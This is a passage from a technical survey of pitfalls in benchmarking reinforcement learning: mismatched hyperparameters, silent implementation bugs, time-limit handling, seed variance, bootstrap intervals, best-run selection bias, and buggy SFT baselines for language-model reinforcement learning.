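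Recommended settings can also depend on the program. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) studied TRPO and DDPG because many papers used them as baselines with inconsistent results. For TRPO on the half-cheetah, one earlier source reported a peak average return of 2,889 after about 10,000 episodes, and another reported 4,855 after about 12,500. A new algorithm that reached 4,000 would beat the first TRPO result but not the second.

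Islam and colleagues then tried to find out which settings suited DDPG. On the half-cheetah, they recommended a large network with layers of 400 and 300 units, rewards at their original scale, and a batch size of 128. Their program came from the developers of another algorithm. Hundal and colleagues repeated these three experiments with the DDPG program from Stable Baselines3:

| Setting | Best value in the 2017 study | Result with the other program |
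|---|---|---|
| Network | 400 and 300 units | Tied with a network of 100 and 100 units |
| Reward scale | Unchanged rewards | No clear difference between scales |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 again |

Two of the three conclusions changed, but only from a clear winner to a tie. Five runs per setting may also be too few to detect a real difference. The network comparison may not be an exact repeat, because the text of the 2017 paper lists a network with two layers of 64 units, while the new study used two layers of 100. Even so, someone who followed the original advice with the newer program would have seen little or no benefit from two of the three recommendations. Tuned settings suit a particular program as well as a particular task, so copying them into another library can leave the baseline poorly tuned.

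### Bugs that leave the program running

The differences so far are mostly defensible choices, but others are mistakes, which are hard to notice because an agent with a bug often still learns something. In 2017, OpenAI reported bugs in six of ten popular reimplementations. They ranged from ignoring the training signal on some examples, which weakens a baseline, to reporting scores above the true ones, which makes it look too strong.

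One of the bugs came from an ambiguous sentence in the 2015 DQN paper, which advised limiting the error term to the range from −1 to 1. Let the error δ be the target minus the network's current estimate. Without any limit, DQN minimises the loss ½δ², and each update pushes the estimate towards the target with a force proportional to δ. Write clip(δ) for δ cut off at −1 and 1. A programmer could read the advice in two ways:

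limit the loss: loss = ½ × clip(δ)²

limit the update: push on the estimate = clip(δ)

The first reading is wrong, although it seems more natural. The limited loss is ½ whether the error is 5 or 4.9. Because the loss has no slope there, the network gets no signal to reduce the error.

| Error δ | Push with no limit | Push with a limited update | Push with a limited loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
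| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |

The correct version still updates the estimate after a large error, but limits the size of the update. It corresponds to the Huber loss, which is ½δ² for errors δ of magnitude up to 1 and |δ| − ½ beyond that. The faulty version learns nothing from large errors but learns normally from small ones, so its scores can look plausible, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the code.

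OpenAI described a similar problem in its own DQN program, which played the submarine game Seaquest badly. The program converted the screen to grey before showing it to the agent, and a wrong weight for green had made the fish invisible. The developers found the error by looking at the converted images. They also advised fixing bugs before tuning hyperparameters, because a search on faulty code may settle on values that compensate for the fault. If someone later corrects the code but keeps those values, the baseline may still be badly tuned.

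### Time limits that look like endings

An episode can stop because something final happened, such as the walker falling over, or because the clock ran out. Many programs have treated the two cases alike, which gives the agent false information. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explained why. Let V(s) be the discounted return that the agent expects from situation *s* onwards. After each step, a typical agent shifts its estimate of V towards a target. If the task is supposed to continue indefinitely and the clock exists only to make training easier, the correct target is

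target = reward, if the episode truly ended

target = reward + γ × V(next situation), otherwise, including when time ran out

Suppose the walker earns 2 points per step, could walk forever, and has a discount factor of 0.99. The value of its state is then 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. When the time limit ends the episode, the correct target is still 2 + 0.99 × 200 = 200. A program that treats the time limit as a true ending uses a target of 2, as if the walker had just fallen. The agent can't see the clock, so it can't tell this state from the same posture earlier in the episode, and its estimate ends up somewhere between 2 and 200.

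A simple calculation gives an idea of the error. Assume that all steps look alike to the agent and that one step in *T* hits the time limit. The estimate then settles where

V = 2 + γ × (1 − 1/*T*) × V

| Time limit *T* | Discount factor γ | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 200 | 182 |
| 300 steps | 0.99 | 200 | 150 |
| 50 steps | 0.99 | 200 | 67 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.999 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

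The underestimate is harmful mainly because it is uneven. If it were equal everywhere, the agent would still prefer the same actions. A robot that falls after 50 steps never reaches the limit, while one that walks well reaches it in every episode, so the false endings appear as the agent improves. They lower the estimated value of situations that only a good walker gets into.

Pardo and colleagues tested the correct target with PPO on the hopper and the walker. They trained the agents in episodes of 300 steps and then let them run for up to a million steps. The agents trained with the correct target did significantly better than standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. In another run, a hopper trained only in episodes of 200 steps kept hopping for a million steps.

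The mistake can also lead researchers to blame the wrong component. An earlier study had found that a large replay memory could severely slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result on one of its tasks, a small grid with a limit of 200 steps, and then corrected the targets. Learning became much faster, and memory size made almost no difference. Before the correction, a large memory had mixed contradictory old and new targets, because the frequency of false endings changes as the agent improves.

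If the time limit is a real part of the task, the agent should treat it as a true ending and receive the remaining time as an extra input. On the hopper with a limit of 300 steps, an agent trained this way learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining some distance when a fall no longer mattered. This behaviour is right for a 300-step task but would be bad for a robot that has to keep going, so researchers have to decide which of the two tasks they are scoring before they compare agents.

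Handling time limits correctly does not always improve scores. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it made no difference on their five MuJoCo tasks, probably because the limit of 1,000 steps was long. This fits the first row of the table, where the error is only 9%. The last row suggests more caution for tasks with distant rewards, since several of the retuned maze baselines described earlier needed a discount factor of 0.999. On a task in which a cart balances two linked poles, Janssens found that CleanRL's PPO did better than the other two libraries' versions, although it was the only one of the three that wrongly treated time limits as true endings.

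### The rules of an Atari game

An Atari score depends on rules that have nothing to do with the agent. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how much researchers' evaluation methods had diverged, and introduced a new version of the emulator with sticky actions. Without sticky actions, the games are deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always lead to the same result. An agent could in principle get a high score by memorising a long sequence of presses, without reacting to the screen.

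With sticky actions, the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and repeats its previous action, usually with a probability of 25% at each frame. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to this, but a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action would play out exactly as planned only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of the time. Sticky actions make most games somewhat harder, so a DQN score from the deterministic version is not a fair baseline for an agent tested with sticky actions, or vice versa.

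Programs also differ in whether a training episode ends when the player loses a life or only when the game is over. The maximum episode length has changed too, from the five minutes that Pardo and colleagues gave to half an hour in the newer library that Hundal and colleagues used. An agent that survives throughout and scores at a steady rate would earn six times as many points under the longer limit. Dividing by a human score doesn't remove this effect unless the human played under the same limit.

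### Scores copied from another version

A baseline score copied from an earlier paper is comparable only if the environment has stayed the same, and a shared name doesn't guarantee that. Versions of a MuJoCo task, such as Walker2d-v1 and Walker2d-v4, can differ in their reward formulas, penalties and numerical details. The release of the physics simulator can also differ, and Andrychowicz and colleagues noted that this slightly changes the behaviour of some tasks.

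Janssens tried to reproduce the scores from the original PPO, TD3 and SAC papers, using the original hyperparameters as far as each library allowed. Across the three libraries, 38.9% of the results matched the published score, 31.5% were significantly worse and 29.6% significantly better. The original papers used versions 1 and 2 of the tasks, but Janssens used version 4 because the older software was difficult to run on the university's computers. The mismatches therefore combine the effects of different programs, task versions and chance.

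A copied score can make a baseline look too weak or too strong, so no standard correction will fix it. Running the baseline again alongside the new method avoids the problem. If rerunning it is impractical, the new experiment has to use the version of the environment that produced the copied score.

### Silent defects in a charging simulator

Researchers who build their own environments have even more opportunities for error, since few other people run the code. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, audited their own benchmark, in which an agent assigns electric cars to charging stations in simulations of Rabat and Tangier. The benchmark compared random choice, a hand-written rule, tabular Q-learning, DQN and a DQN variant. The audit uncovered five defects, although the simulations had run without error messages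 and produced believable results. The last column gives a quick test for each defect.

| Defect | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the environment drew from one stream of random numbers | Runs with the same seed had different station failures | The same seed must produce the same failures for every agent |
| A limit on rewards, part of a later fix, also applied to the "before" version | The before-and-after comparison was contaminated | Switching off the fix must restore the old rewards exactly |
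| The program rescaled a distance twice | At the end of a charge, the penalty for detours shrank to at most 1/10,000 of its intended size for the two DQN agents | A known distance must give a penalty in the expected range |
| The program counted a rejected car again every second | One set of runs recorded 9,402 rejections per episode for 75 cars | One rejected car must add exactly one to the count |
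| Four documented inputs never reached the network | The DQN agents received 13 numbers instead of 17 | The input length must match the documentation |

The third defect is especially damaging for a comparison because it gave the agents different goals on what was nominally the same task. The table-based agent received distances in metres and kept the full penalty, so it was learning to avoid detours, while the DQN agents had almost no reason to avoid them when a charge ended.

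The first defect matters because researchers often pair runs by seed so that every agent faces the same random events. Here, an agent that used more random numbers for exploration also changed which stations broke down. Moumni and colleagues ran 56 new simulations to test whether this had affected an earlier comparison of two reward formulas. The failures did differ, but correcting the defect did not detectably change the conclusion. Networks with 13 and 17 inputs also chose different actions in about 16% of situations, but waiting times and energy delivered did not differ significantly. Both experiments suggest that a real defect does not always overturn a result, though with only seven seeds they could have missed moderate effects.

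The team turned these lessons into a checklist of eight tests, none of which needs a full set of new training runs. When they later rebuilt the benchmark, three of the tests helped expose two new defects. One defect kept cars from leaving after they had finished charging, so the stations stayed full through 585 recorded episodes in a row. The team also found three more defects that the checklist did not cover. This evidence comes from one project, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

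### Unequal practice in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark

Agents tested in the same environment can also have very different opportunities to learn it. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, consists of 134 text-based adventure games that track harmful behaviour as well as points. One of its main findings was that a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise points behaved less morally than random play, while agents built on language models could do better than it on both points and behaviour.

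The reinforcement learning agent trained separately on each game for 50,000 steps, and the researchers kept the version with the highest training score. A game lasts about 100 steps, so this amounts to roughly 500 complete games. The released code appears to run 16 copies of the game at once, which would bring the total to 8,000. The language models had no practice, saw only the current scene, and had no memory of what had happened earlier in the game.

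The comparison therefore mixes the effect of agent type with the effect of practice. An agent that has played a game thousands of times for points should score higher than a newcomer, and it has also had far more chances to discover that harmful actions earn points. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a language model on the same games for the same reward, or at least let it play repeatedly and remember earlier attempts. The original comparison is more defensible as a test of how people would have used each system in 2023, when language models usually came ready-made and reinforcement learning agents had to learn each game from scratch.

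The choice of games also affected the result. The reported averages cover 30 of the 134 games. The benchmark's developers selected these 30 because points and harm went together in them, so an agent that maximises points will almost inevitably do more harm there. Its behaviour in these games is weak evidence of how it would behave in the other 104, where harmful actions may earn nothing or even lose points.

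## Random seeds and statistical uncertainty

Even when two algorithms are tuned equally thoroughly, implemented correctly and run in the same environment, the worse one may score higher by chance. A lucky exploratory action early in a run changes what the agent learns from next, so small differences between runs can grow during training. With only a few runs per algorithm, this noise can be larger than the true performance gap between the algorithms.

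### Two groups of runs from one program

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on the half-cheetah task, changing only the random seed, and averaged the learning curves in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms. A t-test over the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, well below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A researcher comparing two algorithms with five seeds each could therefore mistake variation between seeds for a significant improvement.

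Later accounts sometimes get this experiment wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, for example, says it tested PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on six MuJoCo environments, although TD3 and SAC did not exist at the time. The original paper tested TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR (a relative of TRPO) on four environments, and its seed experiment used only TRPO on the half-cheetah.

Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so a single striking split doesn't show how often chance produces such a gap. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) also found a "significant" difference (p = 0.031) between two groups of five runs of identical DDPG code. To measure how often such false alarms occur, they repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one DDPG agent. With five runs per group and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, a test using bootstrap intervals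 (explained below) had a rate of about 10%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, was only slightly above 5%.

A large gap between two algorithms' scores can also be inconclusive. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, ACKTR scored 44% more than DDPG on the walker, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −81% to +112%.

### One hundred runs per game on Atari 100k

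Agarwal and colleagues asked how many published rankings would hold if the experiments were repeated. They trained six agents 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, a benchmark on which most papers had used three or five runs per game. With some extra runs of DER, this came to 18,200 runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. They then drew small sets of these runs, treated each set as a separate paper's results, and measured how much the results varied.

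The agents included DER and OTR (Kielak's modified Rainbow). CURL adds training on altered versions of the same image, DrQ learns from slightly altered images directly, and SPR also learns to predict its own future internal representations of the game. SUNRISE, which trains several networks together, entered the comparison through its published scores. Several published claims looked much weaker afterwards:

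| Published ranking | What the new analysis found |
|---|---|
| OTR above DER | DER may be better |
| CURL above DER | DER is better under the same scoring rules |
| SUNRISE above DER | Much of the gain can come from the scoring rules |
| SPR above DrQ | With five runs, the difference in median score could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.18 |

Chance may not be the only cause of the first reversal. The researchers had to write their own versions of DER and OTR, and they gave DER an update horizon of 10 instead of 20, so different code and settings may explain part of it. The uncertain result for SPR also doesn't rule out an improvement. In one SPR comparison, the improvement was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more.

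The usual summary, the median over games, was still quite uncertain even with 50 runs, and with few runs it was also biased. SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over DrQ(ε). The interquartile mean (IQM) had much less bias and needed far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

The same problem affected other benchmarks. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On the full-length Atari benchmark, the intervals for Rainbow and M-IQN, a descendant of DQN, overlapped heavily, although the M-IQN paper had reported a higher median for M-IQN. All of these agents are now old, and the study did not rank current ones.

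### Calculating a bootstrap interval

A bootstrap confidence interval estimates how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new seeds. Since they can't afford thousands of repeats, they resample the runs they already have. For *N* runs on each of *M* tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified version:

1. For one task, draw *N* scores at random from its *N* runs, putting each score back after drawing it. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
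2. Do the same separately for every other task.
3. Calculate the IQM of all the drawn scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times. The researchers used 50,000 repeats.
5. Sort the resulting IQMs. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

"Stratified" refers to drawing separately for each task, which prevents a resample from containing mostly easy tasks by accident.

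Suppose an agent scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on walking and 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on hopping. The middle four of the eight scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, so the interquartile mean (IQM) is 0.60. One resample might contain 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for walking and 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for hopping. Its middle four scores are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so its IQM is 0.525. The spread of IQMs over thousands of resamples determines the confidence interval.

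To compare two algorithms, researchers should resample the results of both and calculate the difference each time. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the data support a real gap. Checking whether the algorithms' separate intervals overlap is a weaker test, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear.

The bootstrap works only if the existing runs are reasonably representative of all possible runs. On Atari 100k, intervals for the IQM over all games were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were not enough. Colas and colleagues, who studied single tasks, advise against using a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

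Rare failures are especially easy to miss. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs failed badly on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. The chance that ten runs contain no failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A bootstrap interval computed from ten good runs will be narrow and too high, because resampling them can never produce a bad one. About 20 runs were enough for accurate intervals in this case.

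Individual runs can differ widely even when the interval for the average is narrow. In one experiment by the same team, DQN averaged about −425 on Mountain Car, but most runs ended near −450 and a few near −250. Adding runs makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't make the agent more reliable. For someone who will train only one agent, the researchers suggest a tolerance interval, a range that should contain a stated share of all runs, such as 90%.

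Bootstrapping over runs also treats the set of tasks as fixed. Resampling the games too estimates how the score might change with a different set of games, and Agarwal and colleagues obtained much wider intervals on Atari when they did this.

### The probability of improvement

A difference in IQM doesn't show how often one algorithm beats the other. The probability of improvement does this by comparing every run of algorithm X with every run of algorithm Y on the same task. For *N* runs of X and *K* runs of Y,

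P(X > Y) = (1 / *NK*) × (sum of S(x, y) over all pairs of runs)

where S(x, y) is 1 if X's score is higher, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if Y's score is higher. The overall figure is the average of P(X > Y) over all tasks. With three invented runs each, there are nine pairs:

| | Y scores 40 | Y scores 70 | Y scores 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X scores 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X scores 70 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
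| X scores 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is 5.5, so the probability of improvement is 5.5 / 9 = 0.61. A value of 0.5 means neither algorithm tends to score higher.

This measure ignores the size of a win. If X's best run had scored 9,000 instead of 90, the result would still be 0.61. It also needs a confidence interval, since three runs per side are very few. If two algorithms are identical and no scores are equal, there is a one in ten chance that all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other. A score of 1 or 0 on a single task is therefore weak evidence of a difference.

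Agarwal and colleagues applied the measure to Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, an algorithm it was claimed to improve on. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities between 50% and 70%.

### Why the best run favours unstable algorithms

Some papers have reported the best of several runs, or the highest point of a learning curve, instead of an average. This raises every algorithm's score, but it raises an erratic algorithm's score more. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution:

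| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 60 | 55 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 5 | 20 |
| Expected best of five runs | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Expected best of ten runs | 67.7 | 85.8 |

B is worse on average, but it looks much better if each side reports only its best run. Reporting the peak score within a run similarly favors agents whose scores fluctuate. An agent whose score swings between 40 and 80 has a peak of 80, while one that stays at 60 has a peak of 60.

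CURL's reported score was the highest of ten evaluations during training, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it far exceeded CURL's published results. SUNRISE's developers had picked the best of eight configurations separately for each game, with three runs of each. The researchers imitated this with DER by varying a hyperparameter that had no effect, so all eight configurations were identical. Picking the highest-scoring one for each game reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage by chance.

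Training ten agents and keeping the best is a different algorithm from training one, and it requires ten times as much training. Even if a real user would do this, a fair test would repeat the whole procedure several times, allow the baseline to do the same, and test each chosen agent on fresh episodes.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to help invent reinforcement learning algorithms, follows part of this advice. Its pipeline picks the highest-scoring candidate program, and the researchers then rerun that program for the comparison with PPO and DQN. The new scores were slightly lower than the selection scores on seven of nine tasks.

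One of its results also shows how misleading three runs can be. On Mountain Car, each run of the winning program either solved the task, with a return of about −130, or failed, with a return of exactly −200. Two runs failed in a set of three, which averaged −178.6, and two failed in a set of ten, which averaged −144.9. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one in ten sets of three runs will contain at least two failures.

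### What a shared seed equalises

Researchers often give every algorithm the same seeds, for example 0 to 4, but this doesn't make luck equal. A seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers a program receives, and different algorithms can use the same sequence differently.

Patterson and colleagues describe two agents that differ only in the size of their networks. If the whole program shares one random-number generator, initializing the larger network's weights uses more random numbers. The environment then receives different numbers for each agent, so the two start their first episode in different places. The agents in the charging simulator faced different station failures under the same seed for the same reason.

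Sharing seeds between two agents can't remove the noise from training, even if the agent and the environment use separate random number generators. Separate generators allow both agents to start in the same place and face the same random events, provided those events don't depend on the agents' behaviour. But once the agents choose different actions, they reach different situations and collect different data. For example, the same random push may hit one robot in mid-stride and the other while it is falling.

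Graphics processors add randomness of their own. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, they found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to plan for this variation, since exact repeatability on such hardware is often impractical.

Pairing runs by seed can still make a comparison more precise. If the scores of algorithms A and B have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, and ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same seed, then with *n* seeds

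variance of the average difference = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / *n*

If both standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.9, pairing removes 90% of the variance. If ρ is zero, it removes none.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared an agent with memory to one without on a small grid task, using the same 30 seeds for both. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 percentage points across seeds. If the runs had been independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²) ≈ 12 points. The published interval for the paired difference implies about the same value, so sharing seeds removed almost no noise, even though rerunning a seed on the same laptop reproduced the network weights exactly.

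In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found that pairing reduced variance in a simulated economy where a government agent learns tax policy with or without a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the estimated effect of a basic income on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039, with an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when runs were paired by seed and −0.097 to 0.018 when the same runs were treated as independent. Sharma suggests that a given seed tends to lead both versions to similar tax policies, which is plausible because they differ by only one policy instrument. DQN and SAC differ much more, so shared seeds may not help as much in comparing them.

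Pairing runs by seed takes no extra computation and usually does no harm, unless the paired scores are negatively correlated. Researchers should still estimate the benefit from the data and should never choose seeds by their scores, because that amounts to reporting the best run.

### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on the size of the gap compared with the noise. Suppose two algorithms have the same standard deviation σ between runs, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% threshold. For independent runs, a standard approximation is

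runs per algorithm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / gap)² ≈ 16 × (σ / gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

| True gap | Runs per algorithm |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 |
| σ | 16 |
| σ/2 | 63 |
| σ/4 | about 250 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to training language models with reinforcement learning, where the measured standard deviation between runs was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points required 16 seeds per method, 3 points required 44, and 2 points required about 99. The σ in this formula must be the standard deviation between training runs. Testing one trained agent on thousands of extra episodes gives a more precise score for that agent, but doesn't show how another run would turn out.

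Reveron-Fonseca separated training noise from evaluation noise by testing every trained agent several times. For the final success rate, most of the variation came from training, so detecting a 5-point gap took 43 pairs of runs with one evaluation per run and still took 36 with three. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, about 76% of the variation came from evaluation, and repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of 30 agents. Using three evaluations instead of one cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in the share of agents that passed from 93 to 46.

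Researchers don't know σ in advance, so they have to estimate it from a pilot study. Colas and colleagues ran two versions of DDPG five times each on the half-cheetah. The averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant in a t-test. They calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a gap of that size, and ten runs a 19% chance. With ten runs, the difference was clearly significant. But a pilot with five runs can badly underestimate σ. In one of their examples, such an error would lead researchers to plan seven runs when they needed 17. They therefore recommend using 20 pilot runs and adding a margin to the calculated number of runs.

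*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Adding more seeds narrowed it only slightly. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds because some agents failed to learn. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

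No fixed number of seeds works for every comparison. Mathieu (2023) argues in *AdaStop* that fewer than five runs are generally too few, and proposes running the algorithms in batches, testing after each batch and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. The test keeps the overall risk of a false claim low despite the repeated testing. Adding seeds until an ordinary t-test gives p < 0.05 would produce far too many false claims.

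Running more seeds does not make an unfair comparison fair. JumpStart found that scores usually varied more between configurations than between seeds. In CRAX, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three baselines on one task from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS, a competing method.

A statistically reliable gap between agents doesn't show what caused it. Reveron-Fonseca's agent with memory led by 25 percentage points over 30 seeds, a gap that can't plausibly be due to chance. But in a second experiment with longer training, a memory-free network of the same size came within 3.3 points once it received the current time step as an input. Most of the apparent advantage of memory came from knowing how much of the episode was left.

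### Current practice when runs are expensive

Recent papers use very different numbers of runs, largely because their experiments need different amounts of compute. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every variant with the same 50 seeds and calculates bootstrap intervals for the paired differences. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling electricity systems, uses five seeds and tests each trained agent on 10 to 50 episodes.

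PowerZooJax uses a sign-flip test, which checks how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if each paired difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. If each seed counts as one pair, five seeds give only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. Even when one algorithm wins on all five seeds, the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. PowerZooJax instead pairs individual test episodes, which gives many more pairs. But episodes played by the same trained agent all depend on how well that agent's training run happened to go, so the test can overstate the evidence for a difference between the algorithms.

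*How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares two ways of training language-model agents on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, with only three seeds each. It uses a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples the seeds and then the test items within each chosen seed, so the intervals reflect the small number of training runs even when there are many test items. The intervals exclude zero in all three environments, but the researchers acknowledge that the intervals' coverage is only approximate with three seeds.

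The new method led in all nine pairings of seed and environment. If the methods were equally good and each pairing were an independent coin toss, this would happen about once in 512 experiments. The result is decent evidence that the new method is better in these environments, but it gives little information about the size of the improvement or about failures that occur in one run out of twenty.

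## Weak baselines in reinforcement learning for language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. These models have little in common with the walker, but papers still support new training methods by showing that they outscore baselines, and some of those baselines were badly flawed. In April 2026, one team found that two software bugs had weakened the standard baseline against which a family of new methods had been compared. After the team fixed the bugs, the baseline beat all five new methods in the comparison on mathematics.

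### How language models learn from solutions and rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model, token by token. SFT is essentially behaviour cloning applied to text.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions. A program checks each final answer and typically returns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *What Broke & Why* points out that such checks take almost no compute and always give the same answer the same score, but they don't work for open-ended requests where no program can recognise a good answer.

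The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. As *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) explains, GRPO has no critic. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO compares them with each other:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that almost never succeeds therefore improves very slowly, which is one reason to run SFT first.

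Two baselines matter in reinforcement learning for language models. Scoring the starting model before any reinforcement learning shows how much the reinforcement learning added. The other baseline is the standard recipe, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (SFT-then-RL), which is needed to judge whether a more elaborate method is worth using.

### Two bugs in the SFT baseline

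Mixed-policy methods train a model on both worked solutions and its own answers in a single stage. LUFFY, for example, adds one expert solution to each group of seven model answers. HPT uses SFT on questions where all the model's answers are wrong and GRPO on the rest. Several papers reported that such methods beat both SFT alone and SFT-then-RL.

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to bugs in the software that trained the SFT baselines. The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large networks. When a batch of examples is too large for a graphics processor's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches. It calculates a gradient (the direction in which to change every weight) for each micro-batch, then adds the gradients together before updating the model. To save more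 of the graphics processor's memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser, which carries out the update, in the computer's main memory. With this option on, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser and dropped the rest. With four micro-batches per update, three quarters of the examples would have had no effect.

DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a change meant to repair another fault in the same routine, introduced the bug in September 2024. Limozin later contributed the correction, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. According to that correction, someone had already pointed out the problem in a comment on the earlier change. Until the bug was fixed, the models still learned and produced plausible scores, like the agents with hidden bugs described earlier.

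The second bug gave some tokens too much weight. SFT should minimise the average loss over all tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF, a training library built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss within each small group of examples and then averaged the results. If one group has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average is (2,000 + 4,000) / 5,000 = 1.2, but averaging the two group averages gives 1.5. Each token in the first group then counts four times as much as one in the second.

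The DeepSpeed bug affected only the baselines. The mixed methods ran on verl, a library that doesn't use DeepSpeed, while their developers trained the SFT baselines with OpenRLHF or another affected library. The weighting bug wasn't limited to the baselines, because early versions of verl had it too. Limozin and colleagues corrected it in their reruns of two mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT.

To measure how much the bugs hurt performance, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with SFT and fixed the bugs separately. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one test of general knowledge, with three seeds.

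| SFT program | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Weighting bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The corrected program matches verl's separately written one, which is good evidence that the fixes are right. By the earlier gap formula, the bugs added 5.7 points to the baseline's shortfall, nearly all of it from the dropped gradients. The weighting bug made training less steady but had a small effect on the final score.

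### SFT-then-RL after the corrections

Limozin and colleagues then ran the whole SFT-then-RL recipe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. The table compares the recipe with five mixed methods. The mathematics scores are averages over six tests for Qwen and five for Llama. The middle column shows the average over three tests of science and general knowledge, which the training data did not cover.

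| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT-then-RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT, published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
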